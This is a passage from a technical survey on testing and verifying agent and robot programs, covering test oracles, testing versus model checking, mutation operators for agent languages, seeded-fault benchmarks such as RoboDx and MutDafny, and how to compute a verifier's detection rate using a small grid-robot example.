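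This is the same masking that can hide a faulty guard. To expose the change, a test needs a pair that makes the last part true, such as 0–10 and 15–20, which neither touch nor overlap. Adding this pair doesn't change the coverage figure, because earlier tests already covered each decision's outcome. It would also catch a plausible programming mistake, writing "ends at or before" instead of "ends where".

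In 11 open-source Java projects with 51,382 possible branch outcomes, Rahman and colleagues found that 18% of the outcomes covered by tests could be reversed without any test failing. They examined 22 of these reversals by hand. About a third did not change the program's results, so no test could have caught them. Catching half of the 22 required a new input, not just a stricter check on an existing one.

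Rahman and colleagues also sorted the artificial faults that conventional testing had missed. In 53% of cases, the changed decision never came out differently from the original on the test inputs. In the other 47% it did, but the tests still passed. The sampling formula covers only the first group because it counts a fault as found once a run exposes it, when a person or a check must still recognise the behaviour as wrong.

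### Knowing the right answer

In testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right or wrong. For the grid robot, the oracle might be a person watching for splashes, or a line of code that compares the robot's final position with the target. Finding a good oracle is often harder than finding test inputs, and a tool that generates tests automatically may not have one.

EvoSuite, a widely used test generator for Java, avoids the problem by observing the program. It evolves sequences of calls that reach more and more of the code, and writes the values the program returns into the tests as the expected results. This is useful for spotting later changes, but if the program is already wrong, its wrong results become the expected ones. Applied to the grid robot without the "not" in R1, the method would record that the robot stops at (2,0) on a dry grid, and a test would fail once a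 programmer repaired the rule.

Mo, Ulfat and colleagues (2026), in *PROGRESS*, planted 562 faults in Java methods from a collection of 25 systems and had EvoSuite generate tests from the faulty versions. The tests caught none of the faults, almost entirely because of this set-up. Reaching a fault does not help if the expected result comes from the same faulty program, so the result does not mean that EvoSuite failed to reach the faulty code.

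To supply an independent oracle, the researchers then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each method with its documentation and related code and write properties the method should satisfy. For example, decoding a message and encoding it again should return the original. With these properties, the tests caught 328 of the 562 faults, or 58%.

The tests caught some kinds of fault far more often than others. They caught 168 of 236 inverted conditions (71%), the kind closest to a dropped negation, but only 16 of 80 shifted boundaries (20%), such as `>` in place of `>=`. Shifted boundaries show only when a value lies exactly on the boundary.

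The properties would be somewhat less useful in practice than these figures suggest, because the researchers also had the correct programs. They first ran the properties on those and discarded the 64 out of 880 that wrongly failed. A developer with only the faulty program would have to work out for each failure whether the program or the property was wrong. However, even without seeing the code, the model wrote properties that caught 224 faults when given only a method's signature and documentation, including the documentation of related methods.

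A test also needs inputs to which the property applies. Suppose a property applies only to messages that start with "@" and have the right length and a valid checksum. A generator of random text will almost never produce one, so the test discards nearly every input and the property goes unchecked. Mo and colleagues therefore changed EvoSuite's search to favour inputs that satisfy more of the preconditions. On 150 properties with hard preconditions, the changed search satisfied all the preconditions for 70, compared with 18 for a standard random generator, but it still left 80 unchecked.

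Mo and colleagues worked with ordinary Java methods, but the same approach works for agent programs. *Automating Failure Detection in Cognitive Agent Programs*, by Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, describes a test framework that lets programmers attach two kinds of temporal condition to an agent's module. A `never` condition is a safety property, and a `leadsto` condition requires that one thing eventually follow another. The framework checks these conditions each time the agent's beliefs or goals change, stops at the first violation and shows the last instruction that ran. With these two operators and some checks at the start and end of a module, it detected all the failures in the student programs that Winikoff had analysed, and some that Winikoff's tests had missed.

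For the grid robot, such a test might contain `never in_water` and `alarm leadsto at_refuge`. A model checker would use nearly the same properties, so it has no better oracle, but it differs in the runs it checks. If no alarm sounds during the test, the second condition passes automatically, as Koeman and colleagues note of `leadsto` conditions in general. A model checker would include a run with the alarm if its environment can produce one.

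### Testers against model checkers

Tests and model checkers can share an oracle, so we can compare how many faults each finds in the same time. In a NASA study, *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues gave three versions of a program that carries out plans on a prototype Mars rover to four teams of two people. One team used ordinary testing, and another used the model checker Java PathFinder. A third used tools that look for signs of trouble in a single run, and the fourth analysed a C version of the code without running it. Each team had 16 hours per version.

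The organisers had put back real bugs that the rover's developers had once fixed. The teams also found 18 previously unknown bugs, although some of these may have been duplicates. Brat and colleagues conclude that the advanced tools can outperform testing on errors in the timing of parallel tasks, the kind that stopped Remote Agent. They make no broader claim, and one would be hard to support with two people per method.

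Comparisons between fully automatic tools are larger. Beyer and Lemberger, in *Software Verification*, set six test generators against four model checkers on a collection of C programs. They came back to the question six years later with data from two international competitions. Beyer and Lemberger (2025), in *Six years later*, compare how many of 1,173 programs, each with a known bug, the tools could make fail within 15 minutes of computing time. Unlike in the first comparison, the best test generators were clearly ahead:

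| Tool | Type | Bugs found in all 1,173 programs | Bugs found in the 679 programs outside the hardware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFuzz | test generator | 964 | 645 |
| FuSeBMC | test generator | 939 | 651 |
| PeSCo | model checker | 667 | 558 |

Much of the lead comes from one group of 494 programs derived from hardware designs. Outside that group, VeriFuzz found 95% of the bugs and PeSCo 82%. Both winners also combine bounded model checking with fuzzing, so the contest is less of a defeat for formal methods than it appears from the table. Fuzzing runs a program on many partly random inputs and keeps varying the ones that reach new code. Bounded model checking can work out an input that satisfies a condition random changes would almost never meet.

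In the same data, coverage was a poor substitute for looking for errors. The test generator Klee found 541 of the 679 bugs when it targeted the error itself, but the tests it generated for branch coverage found 285.

The competition programs suit testing in some respects. Each has a marked error location, so it is always clear whether a test has found the error. None runs tasks in parallel, so none could contain a fault like Remote Agent's. And because every program has a bug, Beyer and Lemberger could not compare the tools on correct programs, where a test generator runs until its time limit without proving anything, while a model checker may prove the program correct.

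Newer work combines testing with model checking. In black-box checking, a tool tests a system without access to its code, builds a model from the responses, and runs a model checker on that model. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, report that the method detected 96% of the safety violations in a demanding set of industrial benchmarks. It was far better than existing model-based testing methods at finding bugs that need a long sequence of inputs, even when it could learn only part of the system. A partial model is usually all that a tester can get.

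### What running the program adds

Fuzzing can also test robot plans. *Modelling, Verification and Test of High-Level Robotic Plans* (Meywerk, 2023) applied it to a plan for a simulated robot that sorts milk, cereal and bowls onto three shelf boards. The plan first moves everything to a table and then puts each object on the right board. The fuzzer's output determined which objects were present and where they started. After each run, the program checked whether every object was in the right place.

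Meywerk ran the fuzzer 30 times for five hours each, and it found the same seven errors every time. In one of them, an object stood so far back on the shelf that the board above hid it, so the robot never moved it. The quickest discovery took 8 seconds and the slowest 2 hours and 38 minutes. Nobody had to write contracts, invariants or a formal model of the kitchenware.

The experiment also tested whether coverage is a good sign of when to stop testing. Branch coverage reached its maximum after 98 seconds on average, but almost half of the errors first appeared after that. Meywerk proposes instead counting the different actions the robot has performed, with placing a bowl with the left arm, for example, counted separately from placing it with the right. This measure was a much better guide. It took nearly two hours on average to reach its maximum, and only 2 of the 210 discoveries came later.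 However, the experiment covered only one plan in one room, and nobody knows whether there was an eighth error.

A simulator can also expose mistakes in the formal model that a verifier relies on. Meywerk ran plans for a kitchen robot in both a formal model and a simulator and looked for differences in the results. In the model, an object stayed in the robot's gripper while the robot moved, but in the simulator the robot sometimes dropped it, as real robots do. In another case, the robot left a drawer open after finding a spoon in it, and the drawer then blocked its way. The model had no rule that an open drawer is an obstacle, so a proof based on it would have missed the collision. The comparison also revealed a fault in the plan, because the robot should have closed the drawer. Meywerk needed less than five minutes of simulation for each plan.

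Simulators leave things out, so engineers also test physical machines. The Remote Agent deadlock first appeared on the real spacecraft after thousands of runs on the ground.

Even verifiers need testing, because they are programs themselves. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how researchers tested Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code, on random programs from Csmith, a generator meant for testing compilers. They found fifty bugs in Frama-C, which its developers fixed. The tests also revealed faults in Csmith, because Frama-C detected programs with undefined behaviour, which Csmith was designed never to produce.

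### 800 agents that had never failed

Verification can still be useful after a program has passed extensive tests, though it may not find a fault. In *Formal Verification of 800 Genetically Constructed Automata Programs*, Lukin, Buzdalov and Shalyto (2014) examined 800 small agent programs that a genetic algorithm had evolved in earlier work, all of which had come through extensive testing without a failure. Each agent moves on an infinite grid with obstacles of finite size. It knows its own position and the target's, senses only the square directly ahead, and can remember one earlier position. It must reach the target or, if obstacles enclose the target, report that it is unreachable.

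No number of tests can settle whether such an agent is correct, since there are infinitely many possible grids. A model checker can't search them all either. Lukin and colleagues therefore combined a search with a proof:

1. They looked at a few agents and guessed that they followed a known strategy called BUG-2. An agent using it heads for the target, follows the edge of any obstacle in its way, and leaves the edge when it can get closer again.
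2. They described this strategy in 31 temporal formulas.
3. They proved by hand that any agent satisfying the formulas solves the problem on every grid.
4. They used SPIN to check each agent against the formulas, with a finite model that includes only the agent's immediate surroundings.

They did this twice for each agent, once with the agent going round obstacles clockwise and once anticlockwise. The 1,600 checks took about two days on a 32-core server.

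The 231 agents that passed the check are correct on every grid, including grids far larger than any test could use. The other 569 are undecided. An agent can fail the check because it is wrong, because it uses a different strategy, as at least one of them does, or because the finite model allows things that cannot happen on a real grid, such as a target that moves. Lukin and colleagues expect that someone could prove more agents correct by starting from a different guess about how they work.

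## How faults are seeded

Nobody knows how many of the 569 undecided agents are faulty or, therefore, how many faults the check on them would miss. Measuring that requires programs with known faults, which researchers usually make by planting the faults themselves. A copy of a program with one planted fault is called a mutant.

### One edit at one place

A mutation tool works in three steps:

1. Parse the program into its parts. R1 of the grid robot has a guard and an action. The guard has two conditions, `B right(X,Y)` and `~B flooded(X,Y)`, and the tilde is a separate part of the second.
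2. Apply one mutation operator at one place and leave the rest unchanged. "Remove a negation" fits one place in R1 and one in R2, so it gives two mutants.
3. Discard the result if it is not a valid program.

The "Delete a condition" operator applies in four places in R1 and R2. Two of the resulting mutants are the ones with dropped checks. The other two lose the condition that names the next square, which leaves `move_to(X,Y)` without a destination, so the tool discards them. Swapping neighbouring rules gives two more mutants, for a total of six from three operators.

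One of the six mutants, which swaps R1 and R2, is harmless. The robot tries to go down before trying to go right, but it still stays dry in all eight worlds. Savarimuthu and Winikoff point out that mutation testing checks only whether the tests can distinguish a mutant from the original, not whether the mutant is wrong. A verifier compares the program with a specification, so it should accept this mutant if the specification only requires the robot to stay dry.

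### From hazard analysis to GOAL operators

Savarimuthu and Winikoff derived their operators from the grammar of GOAL because operators based on one student assignment might fit only that assignment. They went through the grammar with the guide words of a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method for finding dangers in industrial plants. Engineers apply guide words such as "more" to each part of a plant, asking, for example, what would happen if a pipe carried more of a chemical than it should. Other researchers had already used the guide words to find operators for Java.

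| Guide word | Meaning for a program | Edit in GOAL |
|---|---|---|
| none | the part is missing altogether | delete a condition |
| part of | the part is incomplete | delete one item from a list of rules, conditions or actions |
| reverse | the part works the wrong way round | put "not" in front of a condition, or swap two neighbouring rules |
| other than | something else happens | turn a test of a belief into a test of a goal |
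| as well as | something extra happens | none |

Removing a "not" also reverses a condition, although Savarimuthu and Winikoff list it under "part of" because it deletes something. They avoided "as well as" because a tool would have to choose what to add from too many possibilities.

Here is one GOAL rule with four of the nine mutants that their tool made from it:

| Edit | Rule |
|---|---|
| none | `if not(goal(target(A, B))), bel(holding(C)) then adopt(target(C, table)).` |
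| remove "not" | `if goal(target(A, B)), bel(holding(C)) then adopt(target(C, table)).` |
| delete a condition | `if true, bel(holding(A)) then adopt(target(A, table)).` |
| change `bel` to `goal` | `if not(goal(target(A, B))), goal(holding(C)) then adopt(target(C, table)).` |
| change `adopt` to `drop` | `if not(goal(target(A, B))), bel(holding(C)) then drop(target(C, table)).` |

In the original, an agent that believes it is holding block C and has no goal of placing any block adopts the goal of putting C on the table. Without the "not", it adopts this goal only if it already has a goal of placing some block. With the goal condition deleted, it adopts the goal whenever it is holding a block, even if the block belongs somewhere else. (The tool also renamed C to A, which makes no difference.) No mutant lacks `bel(holding(C))`, because GOAL requires every variable in a rule's action to appear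 in its condition.

The tool made 577 mutants from three example programs. Savarimuthu and Winikoff ran the mutants of two of the programs to confirm that they were valid. They left to future work the search for equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. A quarter of the mutants (146) add or remove a "not", but only one of the 130 edits behind the students' faults did so. Changes to rule order make up 15% of the mutants but 35% of the students' edits. The tool applies each operator wherever it fits, so the mix of mutants reflects how many places each operator fits, not how often programmers make each mistake.

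### Jason agents and their interpreter

*Mutation Testing for Jason Agents* (Huang, Alexander and Clark, 2014) proposes 24 mutation operators for Jason and presents a tool that implements 13 of them. These 13 mostly change large parts of an agent, for example by deleting a belief, a plan or the whole guard of a plan. The tool lacks the finer edits, such as inserting a "not" or deleting a single condition.

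Huang and colleagues tried the tool on a robot that sweeps a grid for garbage, carries each piece to an incinerator and returns to where it found the piece. Ten tests satisfied strict coverage standards for the robot's nine plans. A mutant counted as caught if any garbage was left when its time ran out. The researchers then read through the surviving mutants and judged many of them equivalent to the original program by this criterion.

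One surviving mutant was a real fault. The original program replaces its record of where it last found garbage, while the mutant adds a new record and keeps the old ones. On its way back from the incinerator, the faulty robot stops at any earlier garbage site it crosses and resumes its slow sweep from there, so it may run out of time. The robot's way back did not cross such a site in any of the ten tests, so the researchers added a test in which it does. Huang later showed in the thesis *Mutation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) that operators of this kind can generate real faults in Jason programs.

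A programmer can also write exactly what they intended but misunderstand the language. Huang and Alexander (2015), in *Semantic Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Systems*, imitate this mistake by changing the interpreter instead of the program. For the grid robot, such a mutant might treat the tilde in `~B flooded(X,Y)` as Jason's strong negation instead of GWENDOLEN's weak one. The robot would then stand still until it received explicit information that a square was dry.

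Each of these operators changes how the whole program runs, so it gives one mutant however long the program is. Huang and Alexander defined nine operators for Jason, ten for GOAL and eight for 2APL, a similar language, and tried the Jason ones on two example projects. They judged eight of the 16 mutants to be equivalent. Random tests caught five of the other eight.

In one of the three surviving mutants, the agent takes every plan that applies, whereas a Jason agent normally takes only the first. One of the projects, a robot that serves beer, has one plan for an empty fridge and another for an owner who has reached the drinking limit. Both apply if the last beer in the fridge brings the owner to the limit, which happened in none of the 40 tests.

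### Industrial robots and controllers

Gonçalves dos Santos, Hallé and Petrillo (2025), in *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems*, explain why ordinary mutation operators work badly on programs for robot arms. These programs are mostly sequences of commands, with few conditions or calculations to change. The commands are often text, so a random edit may turn "pick" into "pic", which the robot rejects. Other edits specify movements the arm can't make, or change an angle from 90 to 91 degrees, which makes no visible difference.

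The researchers' own mutation operators change what the robot does or senses. They reverse a movement, skip or repeat a command, flip the sign of a sensor reading or add noise to it. For an arm that picks up a box and puts it down according to its colour, these operators produced 26 mutants, 18 of them with faulty sensor readings. The researchers ran each mutant five times in simulation. They report in the text that the tests caught 77% to 81% of the mutants, but the figures in their results table are 85% to 92%. They report no count for the ordinary operators, so they support the claimed improvement only by argument.

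None of the 26 edits changes a condition directly, but some have the same effect as changing one. In the example program, turning left instead of right has the same result as inverting the test of the box's colour.

Gonçalves dos Santos and colleagues also describe an approach for RoboChart, a language for modelling robots, in which a model checker compares each mutant with the original model. If the two behave the same, the tool discards the mutant. Otherwise, the counterexample becomes a test that exposes the fault. This removes the need to judge equivalence by hand, but it requires a formal model small enough to check.

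In *STMutants*, Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026) made ten mutants from each of 11 programs for industrial controllers, the small computers that run machines such as traffic lights. Each mutant contains one small edit, such as a changed constant, `<` in place of `<=`, or an added or removed NOT. A compiler checked that every mutant was valid. One author then checked each mutant by hand for signs that it was equivalent to the original program, and two reviewers independently judged the doubtful ones and a random fifth of the rest. The researchers dropped two of the 110 mutants because their edits could never affect an output.

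They also had three language models write tests for the programs. The tests by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each caught 93 of the 108 remaining mutants. The paper gives a total of 102 for Gemini 2.5, but its figures for the individual programs add up to 92. The hardest program was a signal sequencer, where Claude's tests caught one mutant in ten. Its faults are in deeply nested conditions and change an output only after several controller cycles.

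These operator sets differ in which faults in a guard they can produce:

| Operator set | Add or remove "not" | Delete one condition | Change the choice between rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savarimuthu and Winikoff, GOAL | both | yes | yes |
| Huang and colleagues, as built | no | no, only the whole guard | no |
| Huang and Alexander, interpreter | no | no | yes |
| Gonçalves dos Santos and colleagues | no | no | no |
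| Kabir and colleagues | both | no | no |

Only the GOAL operators can drop a check from a guard with several conditions. A high score on another operator set therefore gives little information about this fault, which was common in the students' programs.

### RoboDx: faults in navigation software

Dan (2026), in *ROBODX*, presents the largest of these collections. It uses planted faults to test AI agents that repair robot software. Each task starts from correct navigation software for a simulated two-wheeled robot. A generator damages the software with up to three small edits, and the agent gets the faulty code with a description of the symptoms. There are 143 kinds of edit:

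| What the edit breaks | Kinds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| coordinates | 45 | a change of heading comes out at half its true size |
| timing | 37 | a safety timer compares microseconds with a limit in the wrong unit |
| messages | 26 | the controller sends the turning speed under a name the motors do not read |
| control and settings | 35 | the software no longer limits the speed command to the set maximum |

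A program that Dan calls a verifier judges each repair. It runs unit tests and drives the repaired robot through 21 missions that the agent never sees. The robot must visit its waypoints in order, stay within 50 cm of its route and stop at the goal. It must also stop if the verifier cuts the network link. The verifier repeats three of the missions with the whole world shifted and rotated, and checks that the robot's path moves with it. All of these checks are tests, so a "verified" repair in RoboDx has passed a fixed set of runs but has no formal proof.

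The generator accepts a task only if the correct software passes every hidden mission and the faulty software fails at least one of the driving checks, with the same result on a second run. A crash does not count as failing a check. The driving checks catch many faults that the unit tests miss, since the unit tests alone accepted the unrepaired code in 35 of the 94 tasks in the main analysis.

Some faults cause no failure in any mission unless another fault is present. In Dan's main example, one edit makes the robot steer ten times too weakly, and another deletes a cap on its speed command, so it no longer slows down to turn. The weak steering alone causes 6 of the 21 missions to fail, the missing cap alone causes none to fail, and the two together cause 16 to fail. An agent using Claude Opus 5.5 restored the steering but not the cap, and the judge accepted the repair.

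On 50 tasks with two faults, the judge accepted 49 of Opus's repairs, but only 17 of those removed both faults. The other repairs left 32 planted edits in the code. Eighteen of these edits changed settings whose correct values the documentation does not give, so Opus may have detected some of them but had no way to find the correct values.

In a separate trial, the agents had to name the cause from measurements of the robot, without seeing the code. Opus was right on 32 of 44 tasks with one fault and 10 of 50 with two. Part of the difference may be because the agents were not told that there could be two faults. When Opus could use a simulator to check what each suspected cause would produce, it was right every time.

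Dan also tested the judge on repairs with known verdicts. Over 296 tasks, it accepted the correct repair in all 592 checks and rejected all 1,480 wrong ones. However, every wrong repair left the original fault in the code, and some changed nothing, so a judge that only recognised the original failure would have got the same score.

A harder test added wrong edits to already repaired software. The judge accepted 132 of these edits in the main set. Dan examined them and found that 118 made no difference to the robot and 12 changed how it drove but still met the stated requirements. The other two broke a requirement by leaving the robot spinning on the spot at its goal. The judge accepted them because its check for a stationary robot uses only the forward speed.

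On an earlier set of tasks, the judge accepted an edit that disabled the code for turning on the spot. The hidden missions never used that code, because the robot starts each one facing within a limited range of directions. Testing the grid robot without ever sounding the alarm has the same weakness.

### Two assumptions behind the method

Seeded faults can stand in for real ones only if two assumptions hold. The competent programmer hypothesis says that programmers write correct or nearly correct code, so a small edit is a fair imitation of a real mistake. The coupling effect means that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones, so seeding one edit at a time is enough.

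For agent programs, the main evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis is that most of the faulty student programs were only a few edits away from a correct one. Evidence from other software is mixed. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, cite two early studies of single projects, which found that 20% and 85% of faults were simple. An analysis of over 4,000 open-source projects found that most real bugs differed considerably from a typical mutant. Stein and colleagues think this analysis overstates the difference, because many reports labelled as bugs are really requests for changes, and repairs often include unrelated edits.

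In their own study, they took 397 confirmed Java bugs and searched for a chain of standard mutations that would turn the repaired code back into the faulty code. They conclude that the hypothesis seems to be true but that the usual operators cannot reliably reproduce real bugs. The operators mainly lack a way to add method calls and blocks of code. The GOAL operators have the same gap. They could not fully reproduce the faults in eleven student programs, seven of which needed an added action or condition.

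The coupling effect has stronger support, and Stein and colleagues cite several rigorous studies that confirm it. It is still only a tendency, because one fault can hide another. Suppose R2 is missing its check and R3 is wrongly placed at the top. R3 has no condition of its own, so the robot stops at once and never moves. Checking □¬in_water exposes the missing check when it is the only fault, but not when both faults are present. Once the order is corrected, the missing check can do harm, so it is worth running the verifier again after every repair.

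Researchers also measure coupling for individual mutants. In *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023), a mutant is coupled to a real bug if every test that catches the mutant also reveals the bug. Such a mutant is a good substitute for the bug, since a test written to catch one is likely to catch the other. Such evidence is scarce for some kinds of software. Ahmed (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, notes that nobody had systematically examined how well mutants represent real faults in deep learning programs.

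### Faults written by language models

Language models can make changes that no fixed operator describes, so the faults they seed might be closer to real ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, generated over 700,000 mutants and compared them with 851 real Java bugs. They measured, among other things, whether the tests that expose a bug also catch mutants of the same code. The detection rate was 76% for mutants written by language models and 44% for those made by fixed operators.

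The models' mutants were also more varied. Almost 70% of the mutants from Major, a widely used rule-based tool, changed a single element of the program, while the models more often changed several. But more of the models' mutants failed to compile, duplicated other code or were equivalent to the original. With GPT-4o, 76% of the mutants compiled, compared with 98% for Major.

More realistic faults can also be harder to control. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by a language model with rule-based ones in OpenStack, a cloud computing system. The model can use the surrounding code to create a fault that would otherwise need its own rule, but it may also change several things at once or replace too much of the original. The study proposes checking that each mutant runs, makes only the intended change, is executed in practice and has an observable effect.

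*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compares planted faults with bugs that language models wrote by accident in hardware designs. Twelve language models reviewed faulty circuit descriptions. For 42 designs, they reviewed both a version with a real bug, left by a model that had tried to write the design, and a mutant with one small edit. In 504 reviews of each kind, they missed the real bug 28 times and the mutant 9 times. Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that was written to look right, while a mutant changes one visible symbol.

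Whether the code around a seeded fault looks plausible matters most for methods that judge code by reading it. A model checker checks only what the program does, so plausible-looking code doesn't make a fault harder for it to find. For a model checker, a seeded fault is realistic if it makes the program violate the same specification in the same states as real faults do.

The real bugs needed screening too. Mahmud found that six "faulty" designs were correct and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before they were removed, these six made up half the bugs the reviewers appeared to have missed.

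### Choosing faults for a safety question

A general set of mutants is a poor measure of safety, because most of them have nothing to do with the hazard. In the three GOAL programs, only 23 of the 577 mutants remove a "not", and an average over all 577 would hardly change if a verifier missed every one of them. It is better to start from the harm. List the actions that could cause it, find the rules that allow or should prevent those actions, and seed faults in them deliberately. For the grid robot with its emergency rule R0, the set might look like this:

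| Where to seed | Faults |
|---|---|
| guards on hazardous actions | drop "not" from R1 and from R2; drop the check from R1 and from R2 |
| rules that seldom fire | drop "not" from R0; drop its check; delete R0 |
| thresholds | change `c < 2` to `c <= 2`, so the robot can drive off the right-hand edge |
| rule order | put R0 below R1; put R3 at the top |

Each guard needs both a dropped negation and a dropped check, because the two faults cause errors in different states. Rare rules need as many faults as common ones, even though rare rules make up little of the code. It makes sense to seed thresholds with small errors as well as large ones, because tests easily miss small errors. In Safe-ROS, the obvious place for a threshold fault is the comparison that decides whether an obstacle is within 5 cm.

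Fault selection can go wrong if it depends on existing tests. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) uses mutants to judge whether formal postconditions are complete, on the principle that defective code should violate a complete set. It keeps only mutants that fail the program's original tests. This guarantees that every mutant is a real fault, but it removes any fault those tests miss. RoboDx does something similar when it rejects a single fault that passes every hidden check. A set meant to show what verification adds to testing should keep faults that the tests miss, provided someone has confirmed by other means that they violate the specification.

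Researchers should also choose the set of faults before they run the verifier, or they may favour faults it can find. Dan set the selection rules for most of the RoboDx tasks before running any model on them. Even then, a tool can do well by learning the operators instead of looking for faults. Dan wrote a simple program that searches the code for the 143 known edits and undoes any it finds, and the judge accepted its repairs on 84% of the tasks.

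## Measuring a verifier on seeded faults

Once researchers have chosen their mutants, measuring a verifier takes six steps:

1. Run the verifier on the original program, which it must accept.
2. Keep the specification and the time limit from that run unchanged.
3. Run the verifier on every mutant.
4. Sort the results into four groups. A mutant is *detected* if the verifier reports a violation, *accepted* if the verifier finds that it meets the specification, *timed out* if no verdict comes within the limit, and *invalid* if it is not a working program.
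5. Examine the accepted mutants to find out why the verifier accepted them.
6. Run the verifier on correct programs and count how many it wrongly rejects.

The detection rate is then

detected / (detected + accepted − equivalent)

The count excludes invalid mutants, and also equivalent mutants, because the verifier is right to accept them. Timeouts are harder to classify because a programmer whose verifier times out gets neither a warning of the fault nor false assurance. It is best to report timeouts separately and to say whether the rate includes them.

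Step 2 prevents researchers from fitting the specification to the mutants. They may want to strengthen the specification after seeing which mutants it let through, but they then need new mutants to score the stronger version fairly.

### Eight mutants of the grid robot

The grid robot is small enough for the whole exercise to be done by hand. Take the eight mutants in the table below, and suppose that the specification is only the safety property □¬in_water, checked in all eight worlds. For comparison, a tester runs each mutant once, on a dry grid, and expects the robot to reach the target. The last column adds a second property to the specification, which says that if nothing is flooded, the robot reaches the target:

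dry → ◇at_target

| Mutant | Safety property | One test, dry grid | Both properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without "not" | detected | detected | detected |
| R2 without "not" | detected | detected | detected |
| R1 without its check | detected | missed | detected |
| R2 without its check | detected | missed | detected |
| R1 deleted | accepted | detected | detected |
| R2 deleted | accepted | detected | detected |
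| R1 and R2 swapped | accepted | missed | accepted |
| R3 "always" instead of "otherwise" | accepted | missed | accepted |
| **Detected** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

The safety property and the test have the same score, but they aren't interchangeable, because only two mutants are detected by both. The test misses both dropped checks because its grid has no water. The safety property misses both deleted rules because a robot with a missing rule stops early, on dry ground.

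The second property raises the verifier's score to six. It applies to only one of the eight worlds, so checking it amounts to running the tester's single test. The search is no more powerful than before, so the whole improvement comes from checking an additional property.

Neither of the two remaining mutants is a fault. With R1 and R2 swapped, the robot reaches the target in seven worlds and stops at (2,0) in the eighth, where (2,1) is flooded. The original also reaches the target in seven worlds and stops in the eighth, so the swapped program is different but no worse. The last mutant is equivalent to the original. The robot gets to R3 only if R1 and R2 both fail, and then "always" and "otherwise" have the same effect. Without this mutant, the score is six of seven, or 86%.

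Skipping step 1 can make a useless specification look excellent. Suppose the designers require only that ◇at_target hold in every world. The verifier then rejects seven of the eight mutants, a higher score than any in the table. But it also rejects the original program, which stops at (0,2) when (1,2) is flooded. The only mutant it accepts is R2 without its check, because that robot drives through the water on (1,2) and reaches the target, provided the water doesn't disable it.

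### Why a verifier accepts a mutant

An accepted mutant can have one of several causes, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

The specification may be too weak. This is why the safety property lets the deleted rules through, since staying dry is all it requires.

A verifier may also miss faults because the tool is too weak or badly set up. A bounded model checker that explores only two steps detects the two R1 mutants but misses both R2 mutants, which do harm only on the third move. The score for the safety property falls from four to two, although the specification is the same. A bad set-up can do more damage. The environment printed for Safe-ROS never generates the belief `too_close`, so the model checker would accept an agent whose only plan had been deleted, a problem that one seeded fault would have revealed.

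Or the change may be harmless, as with the swapped rules and the new R3.

A detection rate measures a tool and a specification together, so researchers comparing tools have to use the same specification for each, and vice versa.

Trying to raise the score can also lead people to write bad specifications. The property "if (1,2) is dry, the robot reaches the target" holds for the original program and fails for the swapped one, so adding it raises the score to seven of seven. But no designer would ask for this property, because it only describes what the original program happens to do and would reject a reasonable alternative.

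### 118,458 mutants of Dafny programs

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, used this kind of measurement on specifications instead of tools. Their program plants faults in the code of Dafny programs that already verify, leaves the contracts and invariants alone, and runs Dafny again. They applied it to 794 programs, including 51 from two industrial projects:

| Result | Mutants |
|---|---|
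| detected | 76,517 |
| accepted | 30,459 |
| timed out (after 20 seconds by default) | 486 |
| invalid | 10,996 |
| **total** | **118,458** |

These numbers give three detection rates. Dafny rejected 65% of all the mutants. Amaral and colleagues leave out invalid and timed-out mutants, which raises the rate for the whole collection to 72%. They quote 82%, the average of the scores for the individual programs. This average is higher because it counts short and long programs equally, and the programs with many mutants tended to do worse. Counting all 486 timeouts as misses lowers the 72% by less than half a percentage point.

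Nearly two thirds of the accepted mutants, 19,424, were in methods with no postcondition. A change there can violate a specification only indirectly, through some other method that relies on the result. That left 11,035 mutants in methods that did have one, too many to read. Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and examined the 284 accepted mutants in them, which took one person eight hours:

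| Finding | Mutants |
|---|---|
| pointed to a weak specification | 77 |
| equivalent to the original | 157 |
| unclear | 50 |

More than half of the apparent misses were harmless changes, so the raw 72% understates how well the specifications do on real faults. How much it understates this for the whole collection is unknown.

The 77 informative mutants came from just five weak specifications. One belongs to a method that inserts a value into a search tree. Its postcondition requires the result to be a properly ordered tree but not to contain the new value, so a version that inserts nothing also verifies. Three others belong to methods that compare two lists, for example to find the elements they share. Their postconditions rule out wrong elements in the result but not missing ones, so an empty list always passes. The grid robot's safety property has the same gap. After Amaral and colleagues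 strengthened the five specifications, Dafny rejected all 77 mutants.

The results are less conclusive for the faults that matter most in guards. Only 76 mutants remove a "not", because few of the programs contain one, and Dafny detected 64 of them (84%). The mutation operator closest to dropping a check replaces a comparison or a combined condition with "true" or "false". Dafny detected 66% of those mutants that had a verdict. The lower rate would fit the earlier finding that missing checks are harder to notice, but the two groups of mutants come from different places in different programs. Also, if "true" and "false" were equally common, half of the second group's edits do not remove a check.

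Dafny also detected a smaller share of the mutants that were closer to real faults. Amaral and colleagues took 30 mutation operators from tools for other languages and derived ten more from real corrections in the histories of Dafny projects. Dafny detected 73% of the mutants from the first group and 67% of those from the second. Real bugs were likewise harder than planted ones for language models to catch.

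A harmless change can also make Dafny's proof fail, for instance if an invariant written for the old loop no longer fits the new one. Amaral and colleagues examined accepted mutants but not detected ones, so some of the 76,517 detected mutants may be harmless.

They also describe IronSpec, an earlier tool that strengthens the specification instead of changing the code. If the program still verifies, the original specification required less than the code does. IronSpec found two specification faults in 14 methods this way. For the grid robot, it might add the requirement that the robot reach the target on a dry grid. The original program would still verify, which would show that the safety property alone was an incomplete specification.

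### Bugs planted in backend code

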